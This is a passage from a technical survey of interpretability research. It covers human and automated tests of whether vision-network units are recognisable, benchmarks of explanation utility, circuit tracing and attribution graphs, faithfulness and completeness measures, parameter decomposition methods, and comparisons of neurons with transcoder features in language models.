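where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 if the direction uses only one channel and 0 if it uses all of them equally. The made-up concept (2, 1, 0, 0), which is ear with some fur, scores 0.66.

The average was 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16, so ResNet-50's directions are spread over more channels. Colin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more superposition in ResNet-50, but the spread, like polysemantic neurons, is only indirect evidence of superposition.

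People did about equally well on the two networks' channels but better on ResNet-50's directions than on VGG-16's, so a study that tested only channels would have missed the difference between the networks.

### Do larger models have clearer channels?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units, as they might if having more room reduces their need for superposition. They ran the forced-choice task on 767 units, mostly channels, from nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some had learned from about 1 million photographs and others from 400 million.

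People answered correctly about 80 percent of the time on every network when they had photographs as examples. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the most modern designs. Optimised pictures helped people less than photographs did on every network for which the team made them.

These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among those that activate the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the team then made the task slightly harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimised pictures.

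This is a serious problem for explaining decisions, because the photograph being explained will rarely be among the few that activate a channel most. Its semantic dictionary will therefore consist largely of activations in the range where people did badly. The researchers considered whether a channel might respond to different things at the two levels of activation, which would make the harder task unfair. They found no separate peak in the activations that would suggest this.

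Testing every unit in GoogLeNet on people would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a new photograph q to a set of examples E. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α · [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]),

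where plus and minus mark strongly and weakly activating images, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how confident the program is. Averaged over 20 trials per unit, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy, close to the most that the noise in the human data allows. It also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet had the highest score. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, mainly because some of them had many units that scored near chance. During the training of a ResNet-50, the score peaked after the first pass through the data and then declined, perhaps because more complex detectors replaced simple ones for colours and shapes.

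The automatic tests give conflicting results about which directions are clearest. In the 2024 study, a first trial of sparse autoencoders showed no systematic advantage over the original units. Klindt and colleagues, using a similar program on an early layer of a ResNet-50, found that directions from clustering were more coherent than single channels or directions from NMF. When Zhang and colleagues tested people on later layers, NMF did at least as well as clustering. Klindt and colleagues' program matched human judgements only in early layers, so it cannot show which method gives clearer directions in late ones.

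### How well do people do without useful examples?

All these results assume that people choose correctly because the examples have taught them what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this assumption in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026). They replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with photographs from the exact middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such photographs reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, which is 50 percent, but it stayed clearly above that, at 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

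Participants could still use the weakly activating photographs. If those all show corn, and one of the two new photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. This is a milder form of the problem with the fish and the dogs. Participants who know what fails to activate a unit know something about it, but far less than an explanation needs to provide.

The shortcut undermines comparisons between networks most. In the 2023 study, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32. Subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order, leaving ViT-B/32 with 27 points and ResNet-50 with 23. This correction is crude, because people with good examples may not rely on elimination as much. Even so, ResNet-50's 3-point lead in the raw scores means little, because the baselines differ by 6 points.

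The automatic score has the same weakness. Two of the four terms in its formula compare the new photographs with the weakly activating ones, so the program can do better than chance even when the strongly activating examples are useless. This may partly explain why a network with random weights also scored above chance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of a related problem with text, where shortcuts in the evaluation data can inflate explanations' automatic scores.

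Comparisons within one network are safer, but not completely safe. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, photographs may have beaten optimised pictures partly because of the weakly activating examples, since ruling out an answer is probably easier with photographs. Colin and colleagues matched the contrast photographs and still found an advantage for NMF directions over channels, but they did not measure a separate baseline for directions.

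### Pointing and describing

To remove the shortcut, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* drops the choice between two photographs. Participants see an optimised picture, nine photographs that strongly activate a unit, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs the unit is active. They then either click where they expect the unit to be active in a new photograph, or describe what it responds to.

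The units were features that sparse autoencoders learned from the last layers of six vision transformers. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers picked the three features that contributed most to the predicted label, as measured by gradient times activation. An explanation of the decision would list these features, so the study is more relevant to attribution than one that uses randomly chosen units.

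In the table, a pointing score of 50 means people clicked where the feature was as active as its average over the photograph, and 100 means they clicked where it was most active. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Model | Trained on | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
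| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

The last four are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. All of them did worse than ViT-B, the older model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although the model scored lowest on both pointing and agreement. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them is evidently a poor way to evaluate it.

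Models whose features are active in small, well-defined areas did best, with a correlation of 0.91 between this property and the pointing score. A small area shows the viewer something specific, such as a beak, while a feature active over half the photograph could be about almost anything in it. The same models also did better on descriptions, so the ease of pointing at small targets doesn't fully explain the result. The study found no significant link between clarity and classification accuracy, but six models are too few to rule one out.

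Naming a feature can be easier than predicting its activation. In a small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, most participants correctly recognised one learned feature as "branches" and another as "water". But when they estimated how active each feature was in different parts of new images, their estimates had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the real activations. The name "water" doesn't specify whether the feature also responds to wet sand, or how strongly.

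### Do explanations help people predict the label?

Recognising a unit is only useful for explaining decisions if it helps people understand what the network does. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed a test of this for *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants first study some photographs together with the network's labels and an explanation of each. They then see new photographs without explanations and predict the network's label, whether or not that label is correct. Hiding the explanations at this stage matters because an explanation could give away the answer without teaching anything about the network. After three sessions, the method's score is

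utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them.

A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. The benchmark has three tasks, each with two possible labels:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relies on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The network sorts leaves into groups that people without training in botany find hard to tell apart.
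- **Red foxes and kit foxes.** The network gets half of the chosen photographs wrong.

The 2021 study tested six kinds of heatmap on 1,150 people. Some participants saw control maps, which highlight whatever stands out in a photograph and carry no information about the network. The control maps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so just having a map did not help.

In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues ran the same test on their own concepts and on those found by ACE, the clustering method. The table gives average accuracy over the three sessions, with the utility score in brackets.

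| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Plain gradient heatmap | 66% (1.06) | 85% (1.13) | 60% (1.00) |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82% (1.34) | 83% (1.10) | 54% (0.90) |
| ACE concepts | 71% (1.15) | 79% (1.05) | 47% (0.78) |
| CRAFT concepts | 85% (1.38) | 85% (1.12) | 53% (0.88) |
| CRAFT concepts with heatmaps | 94% (1.53) | 86% (1.15) | 52% (0.87) |

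On images of huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts and their locations predicted the network's label almost perfectly, while those who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 82 percent of the time. People who had seen only the concepts did just slightly better than the Grad-CAM group, so much of CRAFT's lead came from combining the concepts with their locations.

On the leaves task, CRAFT beat the best heatmaps by about one percentage point. With about 30 people in each group, that difference is too small to show that concepts work better than heatmaps here, though both clearly helped.

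The fox task was meant to show whether explanations help people understand a network's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for wanting explanations. No method did better than giving people no explanation, and people trained with CRAFT did 8 points worse than people trained without explanations.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines utility as a difference in accuracy instead of a ratio. By that definition, CRAFT raises accuracy by 33 percentage points on huskies and wolves and by 11 on leaves. The survey also proposes measuring how much more often people repair a network's errors when they have an explanation, which would be a harder test than predicting labels.

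### Why recognisable units may not improve predictions

People had also recognised CRAFT's concepts in tests. Fel and colleagues showed 36 experts in machine learning and 37 other people five crops from one class, four from the same concept and one intruder from another. Experts found the intruder 70 percent of the time and the others 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. For sub-concepts from an earlier layer, the figures were 75 and 67 percent, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts. When asked which group a crop fitted better, both experts and non-experts chose the sub-concept over the original concept about three times out of four.

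People can therefore see what CRAFT's concepts have in common, yet on the foxes they predicted no better for it. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network has two concepts, large ears and reddish fur. Each unit of ear strength adds 2.0 to the kit fox logit and 1.9 to the red fox logit, while each unit of fur strength adds 1.5 and 1.7. Both concepts are easy to recognise, and both count as evidence for either species. The network chooses "kit fox" only if the ears are more than twice as strong as the fur:

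2.0 · ear + 1.5 · fur > 1.9 · ear + 1.7 · fur, so ear > 2 · fur.

Nobody could learn this rule from pictures of ears and fur. They would need to know the weights and judge how strongly each concept appears in a new photograph, and people find even that judgement hard unless activations are extreme. Decisions between huskies and wolves are much easier to predict because the presence of snow nearly determines the label. People may have struggled to predict the real fox network's decisions for other reasons, but two similar species are likely to share most of their concepts.

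An explanation can also be easy to understand and apply because it leaves out what the decision depended on, so it may be wrong. Colin, Fel and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. For example, a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a reader. In their experiments, the standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people. The same trade-off applies to CRAFT's concepts, because they reproduce the network's activations only approximately.

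No study has yet compared how well channels, NMF directions and learned features help people predict a network's labels. The recognition experiments compared kinds of unit without having people predict labels. The utility benchmark measured label prediction for CRAFT, heatmaps and ACE, but not for single channels. No one has measured both recognition and prediction for the same units, which would show how much one contributes to the other.

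Neither test has included the neuron groups from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The utility benchmark would suit them badly, because people must learn a rule from several photographs, and each photograph has its own groups. In a fairer test, people would see the groups for one photograph and say which change to that photograph would alter its label.

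## How are units joined into a circuit that explains a decision?

A list of the units that mattered for "Labrador retriever" might contain a floppy-ear channel, a snout channel and a dog-head channel. The list does not show whether the floppy-ear channel raised the logit directly or only by activating the dog-head channel. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experiment can show that a unit affects the output without showing what the unit does. Even when we know what several units do, we may not know how they depend on one another.

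Researchers score both the units and the connections between them, called *edges*. The units and edges that account for a behaviour form a circuit.

### Attribution from one layer to the next

Some of the diagrams in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* already show such connections. Clicking on a channel brings up the channels in the layer below that contributed most to it, and those in the layer above that it supported most. The score is gradient times activation again, with a later unit d in place of the logit. For an earlier unit u, it is

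A_{u→d} = a_u · ∂a_d/∂a_u.

Between adjacent layers this score is almost exact, as a made-up dog-head detector with a constant of −0.5 shows.

| Earlier unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ears | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Snout | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Pointed ears | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The total is 3.1. Without the floppy ears it would be exactly 3.2 lower, or −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The detector's activation therefore falls by 3.1 instead of the predicted 3.2, and only the final ReLU causes this error. With more layers in between, many ReLUs can switch on or off, and the score becomes path-dependent.

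Neighbouring modules of GoogLeNet are not quite adjacent in this sense, because many channels come from a branch that applies two sets of weights with a ReLU between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets together and ignore the ReLU.

A unit may also strongly activate a later unit that has no effect on the label. To score an edge for a decision, one therefore multiplies by the later unit's own gradient:

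A_{u→d→ℓ} = a_u · ∂a_d/∂a_u · ∂ℓ/∂a_d.

If the gradient of the "Labrador retriever" logit with respect to the dog-head detector is 0.5, the floppy ears contributed 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6 to the logit through the dog head.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

*Zoom In* presents three claims as speculative. The first is that networks contain meaningful features, which correspond to directions in a layer and often to single channels. The second is that the weights between features form circuits that people can understand. The third, known as *universality*, is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

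In a convolutional layer, the connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity in the earlier channel excites the later channel where the weight is positive and inhibits it where the weight is negative.

One of the article's examples is a car detector in layer mixed4c. It combines channels for windows, car bodies and wheels from the previous layer, and responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The weights below are made up, but they follow the same pattern, with each grid reduced to three rows.

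| Place in the patch | Windows | Car body | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Let the constant be −3, and let each part have an activation of 1 wherever it appears. An upright car has windows at the top, body in the middle and at the bottom, and wheels at the bottom. Its total is 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 3, so the detector is active. If the car is upside down, the wheels contribute −1, the body 1 and the windows −1. The total is then −4, so we can predict that the detector stays off without showing the network an upside-down car.

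Olah and colleagues regard this as a major advantage of circuits, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They tested their account of GoogLeNet's curve detectors by setting all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. The account is incomplete, however, because the real curve detectors also have many smaller weights whose purpose the team did not understand.

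Weights can also reveal connections that attribution scores miss. GoogLeNet detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over several layers before later channels combine them. In a photograph of a left-facing dog, the right-facing detectors may be inactive. Their gradient times activation is then zero, so they do not appear on the list, but the weights still show the inhibition.

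In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature over several channels that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car channel. Olah and colleagues conclude that failure to separate features during training is not the only cause of polysemantic units, since here the network had a clean car detector and then mixed the car feature with others. This mixing saves channels, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

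A circuit is much harder to read when its channels have several meanings. Someone tracing the label "sports car" back through the network would find that dog detectors contributed to it. If a channel with five meanings feeds another channel with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which cannot be inspected or adjusted separately.

### From weights to attribution graphs

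The weights do not change after training, so a circuit read from them applies to every input. But it does not show which of its parts were active for a particular photograph. If a hedge hides the wheels of the upright car, the wheels' contribution drops from 2 to 0, while the weights in the table stay the same. The detector's total is then 1, and all the positive evidence comes from the windows and the body.

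An *attribution graph* describes the connections for one input. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how researchers make one for a model that processes images and text. They replace each MLP with a sparse network of learned features and hold every nonlinear step at the value it had for the given prompt. This includes the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the others. The model is then linear around that prompt, and the score of an edge from s to t is

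A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s and w_{s→t} is the rate at which t's input changes with it. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits. The researchers remove edges with tiny scores, and people work out the final circuit from the rest.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, such a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model attended to the source token. The fixed values also differ between prompts, so an edge that is strong in one prompt's graph may be weak or absent in another's.

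### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit should reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the behaviour should disappear without it. To measure both, let m be a number such as the logit of the predicted class, G the full network, C the circuit and ∅ a network in which every unit has been switched off. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* defines *faithfulness* as

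f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the result with only the circuit working. *Completeness* applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

f(G \ C) = (m(G \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

A low completeness score is good, despite the name. Suppose the logit is 12 in the full network, 2 with every unit off, 10 with only the circuit and 3 with everything except the circuit. Faithfulness is then (10 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, and completeness is (3 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.1.

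The two small functions of neurons x and y, both with an activation of 1, show why one needs both measures.

| Output | Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x + y) | x | 1 | 1 |
| min(1, x + y) | x and y | 1 | 0 |
| xy | x | 0 | 0 |
| xy | x and y | 1 | 0 |

If either of two neurons, x or y, is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only x is perfectly faithful but leaves out y, which could replace x. If both neurons are needed, the circuit with only x gets an ideal completeness score even though it cannot produce the output.

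Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out units that opposed the label. The vision transformer paper caps such values at 1, because a circuit that favours the label more than the network did does not describe the network accurately. Both scores also depend on how units are switched off. The vision transformer paper sets a unit to its median over the dataset, while other papers use zero or the unit's activation on a different input.

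### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Even a faithful circuit may reveal little about a task if it changes from one example to the next, or if all other tasks use the same units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often these problems occur in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, finding the right name in a sentence and answering exam questions.

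For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top-scoring 10 percent as that example's circuit. The *task circuit* consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units and once with MLP neurons. They used two attribution methods: EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients, and RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

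Consistency was measured as the share of a typical example's circuit that belonged to the task circuit. Specificity was measured by comparing the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the drop from removing another task's. The table gives the result for EAP-IG first and RelP second.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
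| Part of an example's circuit in the task circuit | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were very consistent but hardly specific to a task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task. Circuits of neurons were task-specific but inconsistent, and a first trial with sparse autoencoder features in one model gave much the same result.

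For a single decision, the lack of specificity is a bigger problem than the inconsistency, because "the MLP block in layer 12 mattered" is probably true of almost anything the model does. An explanation of one answer only has to be right about that answer, but the inconsistency means that different neurons may produce the model's answer to the next addition problem.

The neurons may vary so much because the model solves each problem with different neurons or because the attribution scores are noisy, and the study does not determine which. Li and Subramani removed only the units that many examples shared, so they did not test whether the circuit for a single example was right. The neuron circuits were also far too large to read, since 10 percent of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000.

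The two attribution methods also produced very different circuits. For heads and blocks, their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Circuits in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a photograph into hundreds of patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Drawing the connections between all of them would make a circuit unreadable. In October 2026, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* described this kind of research on vision transformers as "still emerging".

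*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* keeps circuits small by averaging each learned feature over all patches and connecting only features in neighbouring layers. The method starts with the last-layer features that matter most for the label, then selects the features in the previous layer with the strongest edges to them, and repeats this step back to the first layer. It scores edges in the same way as the GoogLeNet method above, except that it measures activations relative to their median instead of zero.

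In a circuit for "Granny Smith", the early layers mainly contain features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smith apples combines the colour and the shape. The researchers also traced a curve detector back through features for lines and colour contrasts, as Olah and colleagues had done in GoogLeNet. The two networks have very different designs, so this is some evidence for universality.

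Across 1,500 photographs and a range of circuit sizes, faithfulness averaged 94 percent in a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and 85 and 82 percent in two general-purpose models. Circuits of randomly chosen features reached only about 30 percent. In the completeness test, removing a circuit from the first model destroyed 99.6 percent of the measured behaviour. Removing a random circuit destroyed 78 percent, so most of that effect is weak evidence that the method found the right features.

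The researchers also used a circuit to correct an error. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and in the circuit for one photograph, a graffiti feature fed into the freight-car feature. The researchers removed misleading features like this for seven classes. The network's score for telling real examples of a class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. A feature found in one photograph's circuit therefore affected many other images. However, averaging over patches hides where the features were, and the circuit does not explain what the attention heads did.

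Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, instead use whole attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and search for the edges that a class needs. For each photograph x, they take a second version x̃ in which a program has removed the object and filled the gap with a plausible background. They then run the network with a mixture of the two. If r_u is what node u adds to the residual stream, node v receives

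Σ_u [i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃)],

where i_uv is 1 if the circuit contains the edge from u to v and 0 if not. An edge outside the circuit therefore still carries a realistic signal, but one without the object. The program tries removing one edge after another and leaves out those that barely change the logit of the class.

This makes it possible to keep a head's connection to one block while cutting its connection to another, which helps if the head has several functions. Żukowska and colleagues report that their circuits are faithful with up to ten times fewer edges than those from earlier methods. They also found circuits for typographic attacks, in which words written on an object cause the network to misidentify it. Suppressing those circuits made the network more resistant to the attacks.

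Li and Subramani compared sets of nodes, so their results don't rule out class-specific circuits made of whole heads and blocks. Two tasks could use the same blocks with different connections between them.

### Different circuits may use different directions

Using circuits of learned features means assuming that one list of directions suits everything that happens in a layer. Arguably, this assumption may be wrong even if every feature corresponds to a clear direction.

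A language model could represent 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, with one direction for each of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. "Elephant" would be a particular mixture of these attributes. One circuit could respond to that exact mixture and retrieve facts about elephants. Another could respond only to size, which the model also uses to represent houses and economies.

If the features are animals, the elephant circuit has one connection, but the size circuit has a thousand small ones. If the features are attributes, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has up to 50 connections. Combining the two sets does not help, because each already accounts for all of the activations in this space. Using both at full strength would count everything twice, and using both at half strength would connect each circuit to features of both kinds.

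The model in this hypothetical example has machinery that responds to the particular combination of attributes that makes up an elephant. A reader would have trouble recognising that machinery among 50 separate connections, even if treating the attributes as the real units may fairly describe how the model stores elephants. It is unclear how many real layers work like this. For layers that do, it may be better to separate the circuits first and then see which directions each one uses.

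### Factorising the weights

*Parameter decomposition* does this by factorising a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It looks for components P_c that add up to all the network's weights θ:

Σ_c P_c = θ.

Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should use only a few for any one input. But every component is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a great deal of memory. The researcher also has to guess how many components an input uses, and the method relies on gradients to choose them.

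Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid these problems by dividing each weight matrix W into much smaller pieces:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c · V_cᵀ.

Each piece, or *subcomponent*, reads one direction V_c from its input and writes one direction U_c to its output. For example, if V_c is (0.6, 0.8), an input of (3, 4) gives a reading of 5, while an input of (4, −3) gives 0, so the subcomponent writes nothing. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate computations that are in superposition.

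For every input x, a small trained network predicts each subcomponent's *causal importance* g_c(x), from 0 for one that the network can do without to 1 for one that it needs. The program then multiplies each subcomponent by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. Subcomponents with an importance of 1 stay intact, while the others shrink by random amounts. Leaving out a second version of the middle term that masks one layer at a time, training minimises

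‖W − Σ_c U_c · V_cᵀ‖² + β · D + λ · Σ_c g_c(x)^p.

The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. D measures how much the random shrinking changes the network's output, and the last term penalises high importance. The researcher sets β, λ and p.

The shrinking has to work for any combination of subcomponents. Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed them together would classify both as unimportant. Shrinking only one of them changes the logit, so training marks both as important.

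This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that APD could not handle. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a successor, VPD, to a real language model. VPD shrinks subcomponents at random and also searches for the combination of shrinkages that does the most damage. It also penalises subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs.

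The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, making it more than 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. When the researchers randomly shrank the rest, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27 percent of its training. When they kept only the subcomponents marked as important, it predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 percent of its training, depending on the cut-off. The subcomponents capture much of what the model does, but far from all of it.

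### How much of a circuit does one prediction need?

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to explain why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. A search for the subcomponents needed for this prediction found only six. Four carry the information that a princess is female from the token "princess" to the token "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. When only these six are active at the relevant tokens, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

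This circuit more than passes the usual test of faithfulness. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging way to shrink the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that took such damage into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the same kind of attack was then 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but in the full model many others suppress competing words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a large share of published circuits are too small for the same reason.

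They rejected the six-part circuit partly because they want explanations of single predictions to remain valid when combined. A decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the model's output for that text and no other. Every explanation would be short and perfectly faithful, but together they would form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the model works. This cannot happen if unimportant components make no difference in any combination. The components that explain one prediction can then be combined with those that explain another, and the combined set still produces both predictions.

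VPD only partly meets this condition. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the model's predictions had changed moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities. After 320 steps, the distance was 40. Complete resistance may not be desirable, because a thorough search can add up the tiny, random effects of parts that hardly matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues say they do not yet have a satisfying answer to how much resistance is enough.

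The connections between the 150 subcomponents also come from gradients, which can underestimate an effect when an attention head already focuses almost entirely on one token. These connections show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another but not the function that relates them, so the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output.

For "The prince lost", the search that took damage into account kept 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence. The simpler search, which ignored such damage, again found a circuit of six subcomponents. This circuit is enough to produce "his" but does not withstand an attack on the other subcomponents. It also produced "his" for the princess sentence, which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something in the sentence indicates otherwise.

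## In language models, are neurons or learned features the better units for tracing a decision?

Circuits are hard to read when their units have several meanings, so most researchers who trace circuits in language models have used learned features instead of MLP neurons. Several studies from 2026 tested whether learned features are necessary for this.

### Why researchers turned to transcoders

The usual tool is a *transcoder*, a sparse network that imitates an MLP. A sparse autoencoder copies a layer's activations, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output. In a simple design,

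z = σ(W_enc · x + b)
ŷ = W_dec · z + c.

The transcoder is trained to bring its output ŷ close to the MLP's real output while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a learned feature, and features usually far outnumber the MLP's neurons. Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, has 10,240 neurons in each MLP, and the public transcoders for it have about 262,000 features per layer.

Connections between transcoder features are easy to calculate, because every feature reads one direction, e, from the MLP's input and writes one direction, d, to its output. Leaving aside the model's rescaling steps, an earlier feature s directly adds

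z_s · (d_s · e_t)

to the input of a later feature t at the same token. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5, and its product d_s · e_t with a feature that promotes "Austin" is 0.4. It then adds 2 to the Austin feature's input. With SAE features, the MLP's own neurons stand between one layer's features and the next layer's, so no single product gives the connection.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew attribution graphs of Claude Haiku using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to the outputs of later MLPs. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed the model retrieving Texas and then Austin. For addition, one pathway computed the last digit while another estimated the size of the sum.

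These graphs are readable partly because people sort features with similar roles into groups called *supernodes*. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this sorting takes one to two hours per graph.

According to Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the preference for learned features rests largely on automatic tests that rate them as more interpretable than neurons. Anthropic's team also compared the two directly and found neurons worse. But Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison kept the most active neurons rather than those with the highest attribution scores. In GoogLeNet, how strongly a channel responded was almost no guide to its importance.

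### A test on singular and plural verbs

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features, choosing both by attribution, on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and must continue with "are" rather than "is". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which needs "have". Each sentence is paired with one that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. The behaviour to be explained is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

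The team scored every unit on 300 sentence pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and tested them on 40 new pairs. During the test they fixed all other units of the same kind at their average activation. They measured faithfulness, which should be close to 1, and completeness, which should be close to 0.

When units were scored by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. The *down-projection* produces these outputs by mixing a layer's 14,336 neurons into 4,096 numbers. A neuron that detects plural subjects adds a little to nearly all of those numbers, so a circuit may need thousands of outputs to keep the signal that one neuron carries.

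The attribution scores fit the idea that neurons do better because they have a privileged basis. A few neurons had very high scores, so a short list of them captured most of the effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring outputs were mostly in the last two.

Some of the neurons respond to recognisable grammatical features. In sentences like the one about the secretaries, one neuron in layer 17 was active at the subject and responded to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons active at the last word before the verb were mostly in late layers and tracked the verb's form. However, a person had to recognise these patterns. The automatic description of the plural neuron began "words indicating qualities or categories", which would not help anyone understand the circuit.

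### How RelP scores a unit

With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. The gap closed when the team switched to *RelP* (relevance patching), which scores a unit as

A = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a.

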